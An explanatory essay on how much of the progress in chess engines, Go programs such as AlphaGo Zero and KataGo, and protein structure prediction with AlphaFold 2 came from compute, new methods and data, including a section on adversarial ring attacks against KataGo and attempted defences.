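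A better search method can improve a chess program far more than faster chips. If a search stops just after a queen has taken a pawn, the program counts the pawn as won, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Quiescence search fixes this by following captures until there are none left worth making. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as a program without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching those four plies would have multiplied the number of positions by up to a thousand, whereas quiescence search multiplies it by only two to four. Getting the same improvement from deeper search would therefore have taken up to 250 to 500 times as much compute.

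### Deep Blue and the price of beating Kasparov

Deep Blue's designers tried to calculate how much speed they would need. Kasparov had easily beaten their earlier machine, Deep Thought, in 1989, when it searched about 700,000 positions a second. His rating was about 350 points higher, and they added another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra ply was worth about 200 points, so closing the 550-point gap would take roughly three more plies. At a factor of six per ply, that meant searching 216 times as fast, or about 150 million positions a second.

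Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second when it won in 1997. It used a 30-processor supercomputer to control 480 custom chess chips. In a twelve-ply search, software handled the first eight plies and the chips handled the last four, though some forcing lines reached about 40 plies.

The forecast was impressive, but it depended heavily on how many rating points the team expected from extra speed. Two hundred points per ply is about 257 per tenfold increase in speed. At the team's rounder estimate of 200 per tenfold increase, closing the same gap would have required nearly 400 million positions a second, about twice what Deep Blue managed. Experiments with Belle, a chess machine of the early 1980s, also gave reason to expect less, because the gain from each extra ply shrank once the search went deeper than eight plies. Later machines did not show that slowdown, and Hsu and colleagues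 acknowledge that they could not say for certain why.

Deep Blue gained chess knowledge as well as speed before the final match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then he had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, the team made chess knowledge its first priority and speed its second. It redesigned the chip to recognise more features of a position, and let the operators adjust each feature's weight between games. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge. Deep Blue's victory is therefore good evidence that speed was necessary, but it doesn't show that faster hardware alone would have been enough.

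### New engines on old computers, and old engines on new ones

We can't tell from the historical record how much of the progress in chess came from hardware and how much from software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the rating of the top program on a Swedish list rose in nearly a straight line for decades. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress and came partly from new hardware and partly from new software.

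Swap tests do better. The one Thompson and colleagues cite is *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by a blogger known as hippke, who ran a modern chess engine at the speed of old computers. He ran 10,000 games with Stockfish 8, a leading engine from 2016, limiting the number of positions it could search, and used old benchmark results to work out which computers could have searched that many. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue, three years later, needed a supercomputer to reach that level. The better software had the same effect as two to three orders of magnitude more compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

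hippke did not run the test on a real 486, he gave the engine more memory than such a machine might have had, and he estimates that his compute figures could be off by 20% or more. An error of that size hardly matters when the effect is at least a hundredfold. A more serious objection is that nobody in 1994 could have written Stockfish 8. Its developers test proposed changes in thousands of games on volunteers' computers and keep those that win more often. The finished program could have run on a 1994 computer, but developing it took a great deal of later compute.

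New software may also have improved mainly by making better use of bigger machines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and proposed testing old engines on new hardware as well as new engines on old hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) supplied the missing test of an old engine on new hardware. Itatched Rebel 6, from one of the strongest engine families of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind, give or take 63.

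Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, and Stockfish 13 is rated 3,630 on a modern server, a gap of 1,215 points. On the same server, Rebel's rating rose to about 2,689. The roughly 200-fold increase in compute closed 274 points, or 23% of the gap. hippke attributes the other 77% to software.

That split would look different if he had changed the software first. His earlier test gives a rough value for a modern engine on a 1994 machine, which completes the comparison:

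| | 1994 computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | about 2,850 (version 8) | 3,630 (version 13) |

Better software adds about 435 points on the old hardware and 941 on the modern hardware. Software accounts for 36% of the progress if it improves first and 77% if hardware does. The lower figure is probably too low, because Stockfish 8 is an older version than Stockfish 13 and a 486 is slower than a Pentium. The ratings also come from different lists, so the table is only a rough guide. But as in the SAT experiment, each change on its own gives less than half of the total gain, and a large part comes from having both.

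Extra compute helps a given engine less and less. In a test of Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, searching 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000 added 303 Elo points, but searching 4 million instead of 2 million added only 79. New engines get more out of large searches than old ones. The older engine Rebel needed to search about 800 times as many positions as Stockfish 13 to play equally well.

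Over shorter periods, hardware accounts for more of the progress. hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster between those years, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Running Stockfish 3 eight times faster gained 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap on a rating list that compares many engines, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers measured by playing its versions against each other. These games were all very fast, and longer ones might give different results. hippke concludes that no fixed percentage is a good answer, and suggests that software supplied about half of the progress over ten years and nearly four fifths over twenty-five.

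The top row of the table matters most for a forecaster in 1994, because it shows what happens if hardware improves but nobody has any new ideas. After 25 years of hardware progress, Rebel running on a single processor core would still have been rated below Kasparov. Yet Deep Blue beat him in 1997 with methods that were mostly well known by then, searching close to 40 billion positions for each move, about 2,000 times as many as Rebel searched in hippke's test. Beating the world champion was therefore compute-bound for a company that could afford a supercomputer and custom chips, but insight-bound for anyone with a desktop computer.

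### Neural evaluation and chess without search

Until 2020, Stockfish's programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. Version 12 added a small neural network trained to score positions using examples that earlier versions of the engine had searched and evaluated. This design, known as NNUE, came from computer shogi, or Japanese chess. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs, and the program recalculates only what those inputs affect.

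Stockfish 8 predates this change, so its performance at 1994 speeds did not depend on neural networks. hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which uses a much bigger network and searches far fewer positions. It reached a rating of about 3,000 on a mid-1990s Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the compute to do the same. He warns that the oldest computers might not be able to run a large network at all. Neural evaluation therefore gives its full benefit only on modern hardware, especially when the compute used for training is included.

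Google DeepMind went further in 2024 and removed the search. Its researchers used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in each position from ten million human games on Lichess, which produced about 15 billion scores. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. The model scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining possible replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, but it did much worse against other programs and remained weaker than Stockfish.

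This is distillation, as in the learned weather models. The transformer plays without searching because it was trained on judgments that Stockfish had already produced by searching. Stockfish spent about a twentieth of a second on each judgment, so producing all 15 billion would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

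## Go

Go has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Yet when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, beginners could beat the best Go programs. In the early 2000s, professionals could win even after giving a program ten or more extra stones at the start.

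### Why chess methods failed

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with ideal alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 in Go, compared with six in chess. A Go program would therefore not quite reach eight plies with the computation a chess program needs to search twelve.

A shallow search would matter less if the program could score the positions it reached. A chess program gets a decent score by counting pieces, but Go stones are all worth the same. The score in Go depends on whether groups of stones will survive, which may not be clear until dozens of moves later. Quiescence search doesn't help much, because a fight in Go can spread across the board before anyone captures anything. Faster computers let programs reach more positions, but the programs still couldn't score them.

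### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game out to the end with more or less random moves, so it can use the rules to determine the winner instead of having to score an unfinished position. Because one random game is very weak evidence, the program averages the results of thousands. If Black wins 5,500 of 10,000 random games after one move and 4,000 of 10,000 after another, the first move is probably better. The program gives most of its simulated games to moves that have done well so far, but occasionally returns to moves it has tried less often, and so gradually builds a tree of the most promising lines.

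More simulations gave better play, so Go programs could finally make good use of faster computers. In 2012 a program called Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap. On 23 March 2016 it beat another leading professional, Kobayashi Koichi, with a three-stone handicap. At one stone every four years, programs would have drawn level with professionals in about 2028, although two results against different opponents are weak evidence of a trend. But DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 with no handicap, in a match that ended eight days before Zen's second win. Jumps like this help explain why compute accounted for only 49% of the variation in Thompson and colleagues' Go data.

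### AlphaGo and self-play

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It directed the search to the few moves worth examining, so the program didn't have to consider every legal move. The value network learned to predict the winner from a position, which gave Go programs the scoring function they had lacked. AlphaGo combined these predictions with the results of simulated games.

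Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how a single network replaced the earlier two and made simulated games to the end unnecessary. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 to +1. Training repeats the following cycle:

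1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows the tree to a new position and asks the network to evaluate it.
2. It chooses its move according to how many simulations went through each option.
3. When the game ends, the program records the winner alongside every position and the search's preferences in that position.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences, and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result.
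5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next round of games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but 800 of the 1,600 simulations go through it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50%. The search chooses better moves than the network does alone, so it always provides a better target for training, and each improvement in the network also makes the search stronger. This is distillation again, except that the program produces its own teacher. At the start, when the network's outputs are random, the only information comes from the rules, which determine who won.

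Within the search, each simulation picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. For example, if the constant of proportionality is 1, move A with Q = 0.60, P = 0.5 and 99 visits scores 0.605, while move B with Q = 0.55, P = 0.2 and one visit scores 0.65. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher average evaluation.

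AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days, and rated it against its predecessors with five seconds per move:

| Program | Matches against people | Chips used for play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
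| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | none | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics chips and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Later in 2017, DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts AlphaZero with earlier chess engines, which took a great deal of work to adapt to another game.

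### How much came from the method

The strongest program in the table used a twelfth as many chips as the one that beat Lee, so more hardware during play can't explain the gain. To measure what the new network design contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. They compared AlphaGo Lee's convolutional design with a residual one, which adds shortcuts between layers to make deep networks easier to train. They also compared separate policy and value networks with a combined one. Every network then played with the same search and thinking time. The residual design added over 600 Elo, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

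At the historical rate of 246 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 1,200 Elo would have taken about 75,000 times as much compute. This conversion is loose because the historical rate also includes the effect of better ideas. The experiment also favored the older design by training it on games played by the finished AlphaGo Zero. We don't know whether the older design could have produced games of that quality by playing itself.

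Go programs turned out not to need human data. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert moves. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm with human games and hand-built features, lost 89 of 100 games to the final AlphaGo Zero. Self-play let DeepMind use compute to produce training data. Go would have been data-bound if programs had to learn from the limited supply of expert games.

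Compute during play still mattered a great deal. When AlphaGo Zero played its network's most probable move without any search, it rated 3,055. That is nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan with 176 GPUs, but 2,130 points below the same network with search. Five seconds of search would allow about 20,000 simulations at the smaller network's speed, and fewer at the larger network's. This gap understates what search contributed, because the network had also learned entirely from searches.

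Training needed far more compute than play. In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. At around 200 moves per game, that adds up to twelve years of thinking time. Nobody has tested the method on 2006 hardware, but it would probably have been useless to almost everyone then. Go therefore seems to have been insight-bound until researchers combined tree search with deep networks, and the combination worked only because large-scale training had become affordable.

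After that, the compute needed to train a strong Go program fell quickly. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu published in 2019, uses a similar training cycle with many refinements. It beat two earlier open-source programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after 513 GPU-days of training, the equivalent of about ten days on fifty GPUs. ELF OpenGo had won all twenty of its games against top professionals.

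### Scaling laws from Hex

Once the method exists, researchers can measure how much additional compute improves play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of a board. Hex has simple rules, its difficulty depends on board size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones could therefore measure how far his programs were from perfect play, as well as compare them with one another.

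He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours, far less than any of DeepMind's Go programs required.

On every board, the best rating at each level of compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose steadily, then levelled off at perfect play. In the rising part, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones found that curves fitted to the small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones.

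The curves were smooth, though Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a model had learned a key insight. He points out that a toy model gives the same odds. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, then a player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps training a Hex program amounts to sampling strategies and keeping the best, though Jones treats this only as a suggestive coincidence.

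Jones also measured how far training can replace search during play. With ten times the training compute, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating (for example, about four search steps per move instead of 64). This trade-off ends when search is down to a single step. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to part of Jones's search data and accurately predicted the results of larger searches from it.

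In Hex, a forecaster could have used a few small experiments to predict how much compute perfect play would take on a board nobody had tried. But the forecast assumes AlphaZero's method, and the forecaster could not have predicted that method's invention from results on small boards. The largest board tested was also still small enough for another program to play perfectly.

Neumann and Gros found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). By their formula, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training compute if their networks had been up to a hundred times larger and had trained for less time. They warn that the formula may not apply to games as large as Go. A smaller network also evaluates positions faster, which helps in timed games.

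*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that larger networks played worse than smaller ones at some games. Positions near the end of those games came up unusually often in training, and the larger networks seem to have learned them at the expense of earlier positions that mattered more.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

All these ratings are based on games against opponents trying to play well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could query KataGo's network while searching but had no access to its weights.

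The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that played without search, by getting it to pass and end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked that strategy with a hand-written rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

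Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, according to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

Searching longer helped KataGo only modestly against the adversary. A visit is roughly one position that KataGo considers when choosing a move. Wang and colleagues judge KataGo much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97% of games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72%.

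In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the exercise against newer versions, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, adds a result at a higher search budget. The table shows how often ring attacks won:

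| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | original | no search | 100% |
| 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | original | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | original | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
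| May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows for different versions don't form a trend, because each version faced a different adversary and some adversaries had more training. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attack exploiting it won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this version becomes superhuman.

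Tseng and colleagues tried two stronger defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting version of KataGo could beat every attacker from earlier rounds, but the final attacker still won 42% of games against it when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks trained with little compute much less effective against a long search.

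The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the old design was causing the blind spot. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the old design was not to blame. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent with the same blind spots may never reach the positions that would expose them.

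### Average and worst case

In ordinary play, the best programs are still well ahead of people, though perhaps by less than many assumed. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (Son) reports that he asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin lost the first game and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

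The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought as many as six stones might be necessary. Shin said he could not be confident of winning consistently with two. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Three games are also too few to measure the gap precisely. The reports describe ordinary fights over territory, not the ring trick.

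The dispute over whether Go is solved is about which opponents should count. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay, argues that no Go program is superhuman because strong human players can learn to beat the best of them. The usual reply is that KataGo easily beats everyone who plays normally. Both claims are true, but a single Elo rating can't express both. Under Elo, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. But an adversarial program trained to beat KataGo does so, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversarial program.

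Poker researchers used the stricter standard, exploitability, to judge limit hold'em. Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a Go program, because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but KataGo would clearly fail the same test. Average strength is the sensible measure for a player who wants a strong sparring partner, but the wrong one wherever somebody has a reason to look for weaknesses and can practise on a copy of the system.

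More compute has improved average play far more reliably than worst-case play, but this doesn't prove that robustness needs a new idea. Wang and colleagues found that attacking the better-defended KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate, so a lot more of the same training might eventually make attacks impractical. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which suggests that finding attacks with less compute would help a great deal. Both teams also point to untried alternatives, such as training against a varied population of opponents. The best evidence that something besides compute is missing is that a human novice can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on a great many examples.

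## Protein structure prediction

In Go, self-play let DeepMind turn computing power into training data, because the rules determine who won each game. Nobody has an equivalent for proteins. Physics determines a protein's shape, but calculating it that way is slow and inaccurate, so programs have to learn from shapes measured in laboratories. Researchers have retrained the best-known program with less compute, less data or fewer of its special features, which makes it easier than in most fields to tell what each contributed.

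### The task and how CASP scores it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, built from 20 common types. The chain folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but John Jumper estimates that measuring one structure typically takes a year and costs about $100,000, in an interview for Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence.

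The standard test is CASP, held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and give the competing teams only the sequences, so the teams cannot fit their programs to the answers.

To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, the assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as possible. They find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and 90% within 8 Å, the score is 67.5.

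Another common score, lDDT, compares distances within the protein instead. It checks whether pairs of atoms that are close together in the measured structure are the right distance apart in the prediction, again using four levels of strictness. Scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a hinge, and a program predicts both halves correctly but gets the angle between them wrong. GDT_TS falls sharply because only one half can line up with the measured structure, while lDDT hardly changes.

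### Clues from evolution

For a long time, the most reliable way to predict a protein's structure was to adapt the known structure of a related protein that shared at least 25–30% of its amino acids. For other proteins, programs searched for the shape with the lowest energy. This rarely worked, as the computational biologist couteiral explains in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), because the energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes was enormous. Faster computers would have helped with the search but not with the formulas.

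Evolution provides a better clue. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids in a chain touch, held together by opposite electric charges. A mutation that reverses one charge will usually damage the protein unless the other reverses too. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together, a pattern called coevolution, and a program can infer that they touch. But two positions can also change together without touching each other. If position 12 touches 80 and position 80 touches 150, the program may wrongly infer that 12 touches 150.

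Early methods needed many related sequences to separate real contacts from false ones. couteiral notes that some researchers credit most of the progress in contact prediction during the 2010s to the growth of sequence databases. On that view, the field was partly data-bound, and cheap DNA sequencing supplied the data.

AlphaFold 1, which won CASP in 2018, used a neural network designed for image recognition to predict the distance between every pair of amino acids. A separate program then adjusted the chain until it fitted those distances. On targets without a usable template, AlphaFold 1's total score was 52.8, against 36.6 for the runner-up, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

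After that contest, Mohammed AlQuraishi, another computational biologist, wrote that if the trend continued, programs might reliably predict the overall shape of proteins within two more contests, or four years, but he saw no real reason to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs. He also pointed out that laboratories weren't solving new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data wouldn't help. AlphaFold 2 appeared at the next contest, two years later.

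### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for proteins related to its target. The largest database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The program arranges the related proteins in an alignment, a table with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. It can also use related structures that laboratories have already solved as templates.

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other holds what the network has inferred about each pair of positions, such as how far apart they are. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) describes how information passes between the tables in each of 48 blocks. Earlier networks passed information from the alignment to the pairs only once. AlphaFold 2 can therefore use a partial shape to reinterpret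 the alignment, and then use the alignment to improve the shape.

The pair table also has to be geometrically consistent. If residue A is 5 Å from residue B and B is 6 Å from residue C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries for the other two sides of every triangle that contains it. These "triangle updates" make it easy for the network to learn consistent distances, but do not guarantee them.

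A smaller part, the structure module, turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece and starts them all at the same point, facing the same way. Eight blocks then move and rotate the pieces, using the same learned weights each time, as *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* explains. At this stage the module ignores the links between neighbouring amino acids, so every part of the protein can move at once. AlphaFold 1 had to twist the chain at its joints, which Jumper compares to operating a robot arm with 900 joints.

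The structure module uses invariant point attention to determine which pieces of the protein should influence each other. The result is the same however the whole protein is rotated, so the network doesn't have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein.

The program then feeds its prediction back into the network and runs it again, for four passes in total. This process, called recycling, gives difficult proteins more computation without making the network larger. Jumper and colleagues examined the intermediate structures and found that the network settled on a structure for one bacterial protein in its first few blocks, but kept rearranging a coronavirus protein through nearly all of them.

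Training also had two stages. The team first trained a network mainly on laboratory structures and used it to predict the shapes of 355,993 other proteins. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from those predictions and 25% from laboratory structures. This method is called self-distillation. Training the network took about eleven days on 128 TPU cores.

At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error along the backbone of the protein was 0.96 Å. The next best method's was 2.8 Å.

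### How much came from new ideas

Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher than AlphaFold 1 with exactly the same data. His team kept newly published laboratory structures for testing instead of training on them. The two systems did use the same laboratory structures, but AlphaFold 2 also trained on its own predictions. Those predictions added no new measurements, so the gain from them should be credited to the methods.

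Competitors had access to the same public structures and still finished far behind. Thompson and colleagues found that compute explains 87% of the variation, but they studied only five systems, too few to settle the matter.

Jumper says he dislikes how people apply Sutton's bitter lesson, and calls AlphaFold 2 "the opposite of that". Only about 140,000 laboratory structures existed, so his team designed specialised parts to learn more from each one. But he doesn't recommend building in everything scientists know. For example, the team didn't build in the distances between neighbouring atoms in the chain, because every structure in the training data shows them. At one stage, they removed the layers borrowed from image recognition without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate.

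Sutton could accept all of this because he agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first. AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 contradicts the view that scale is all a field needs, but we can't tell from it whether simpler networks will eventually do as well.

DeepMind's ablations show how the new ideas worked together. The table combines figures from Jumper and colleagues' paper with those Jumper gave in the interview:

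| Change to AlphaFold 2 | GDT points lost |
|---|---|
| Remove one environmental sequence database (BFD) | 0.4 |
| Remove another (MGnify) | 0.7 |
| Remove both | 6.1 |
| Remove invariant point attention | 2 to 2.5 |
| Remove invariant point attention and recycling | 12 to 15 |
| Go back to AlphaFold 1 | about 30 |

Each of the two databases seems almost unnecessary when the team removes it alone, because the other makes up for its loss. The same is true of invariant point attention and recycling, which both refine a rough structure. Jumper says his team solved most problems in two ways because that worked better than using one. Removing one component at a time can therefore make an important function look minor. These results don't fit well with *Starting at Go*, which describes the contributions of the separate mechanisms as largely adding up to the whole.

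Even the most damaging double ablation closed only half of the gap to AlphaFold 1, so the rest of the design must account for much of the remainder. Before the interview, invariant point attention was the most discussed part of the design, and many researchers credited it with the program's success. Jumper considers a new way of measuring error more important. It compares the predicted and true positions of atoms relative to each amino acid in turn, so the network has to get each one's surroundings right.

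The slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, describe an early attempt from about October 2018. The team fed AlphaFold 1's predicted distances into a new structure module, and the combination scored about 2 GDT points lower than AlphaFold 1. Results improved after the team started over on the part that interprets evolutionary data. Jumper wrote "All of it" on a slide about which parts mattered.

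### How little compute it took

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and trained it from scratch, which let them follow its progress. The full run took about 50,000 GPU-hours. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 hours (3% of the run) and about 95% after 2,500 hours (5% of the run), and the rest of the run added the remaining accuracy.

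couteiral estimates that 50,000 GPU-hours would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. At that rate, the first 1,500 hours would cost $2,400. Nine tenths of OpenFold's final lDDT is still far above the 0.62 that AlphaFold 1 achieved at CASP in 2018, although the scores come from different sets of proteins. Nobody has trained AlphaFold 1's design with vastly more compute, so we can't rule out that it would have improved. But AlphaFold 2's design evidently didn't need a huge training run to do much better.

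The extra compute did help with details. Late in training, the network learned to avoid chemically impossible arrangements, such as overlapping atoms. Networks trained only briefly also failed to learn some uncommon local shapes. An average score can hide these errors, which may matter a great deal to a chemist.

DeepMind also used extra compute during prediction for the contest, running the main network several times on different selections of related sequences and combining the results. This made predictions eight times slower. The team later found that it added almost nothing to accuracy and mostly stopped doing it.

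In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi (2021) found that DeepMind had relied largely on cleverness, though he had expected it to use computing power on problems that other groups would have to solve with cleverness. For example, cropping long proteins let the team train on pieces of 256 amino acids and still predict proteins of more than 2,000. He guessed that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to match the result, and thought they would find DeepMind's software engineering harder to match than its hardware.

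The cost of the final run excludes the experiments that led to it. Jumper says that a very successful machine-learning researcher is wrong nine times out of ten. If testing one idea takes 1,500 GPU-hours, testing a thousand would cost about $2.4 million at couteiral's rate. DeepMind could afford that far more easily than a university group. Compute may therefore have helped the team reject bad ideas quickly, even though the finished method was cheap to train.

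### What the laboratory data contributed

Ahdritz and colleagues also trained OpenFold on smaller sets of structures. They left out self-distillation, which would have passed on information from the structures they had removed. In some runs they picked proteins at random, and in others they kept only certain kinds of shape. They tested all of these networks on the same set of recently solved proteins:

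| Structures used for training | Number of chains | lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random selection | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random selection | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of known chain arrangements | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of known chain arrangements | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Almost only spiral-shaped proteins | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Almost only sheet-shaped proteins | 21,100 | 0.71 |

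Trained on 1,000 protein chains, 0.76% of the full set, OpenFold slightly exceeded AlphaFold 1's score of 0.62. AlphaFold 1 had trained on over 100,000 chains, which is why Jumper says the new ideas were worth a hundred times as much data. That estimate is reasonable but not exact, because AlphaFold 1's score is a median from the 2018 contest and OpenFold's comes from a different set of proteins.

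The experiment also reduced only the number of structures. Each of the 1,000 proteins still came with its alignment, and the network could use the full sequence databases when making predictions. We therefore can't conclude that AlphaFold 2 would have worked decades earlier, because biologists then had far fewer sequences as well as far fewer structures.

Variety mattered more than quantity. Ten thousand randomly chosen chains gave much better results than 21,100 sheet-shaped ones. Still, the network trained almost entirely on sheets partly generalised to spiral-shaped proteins, making recognisable predictions with many local errors.

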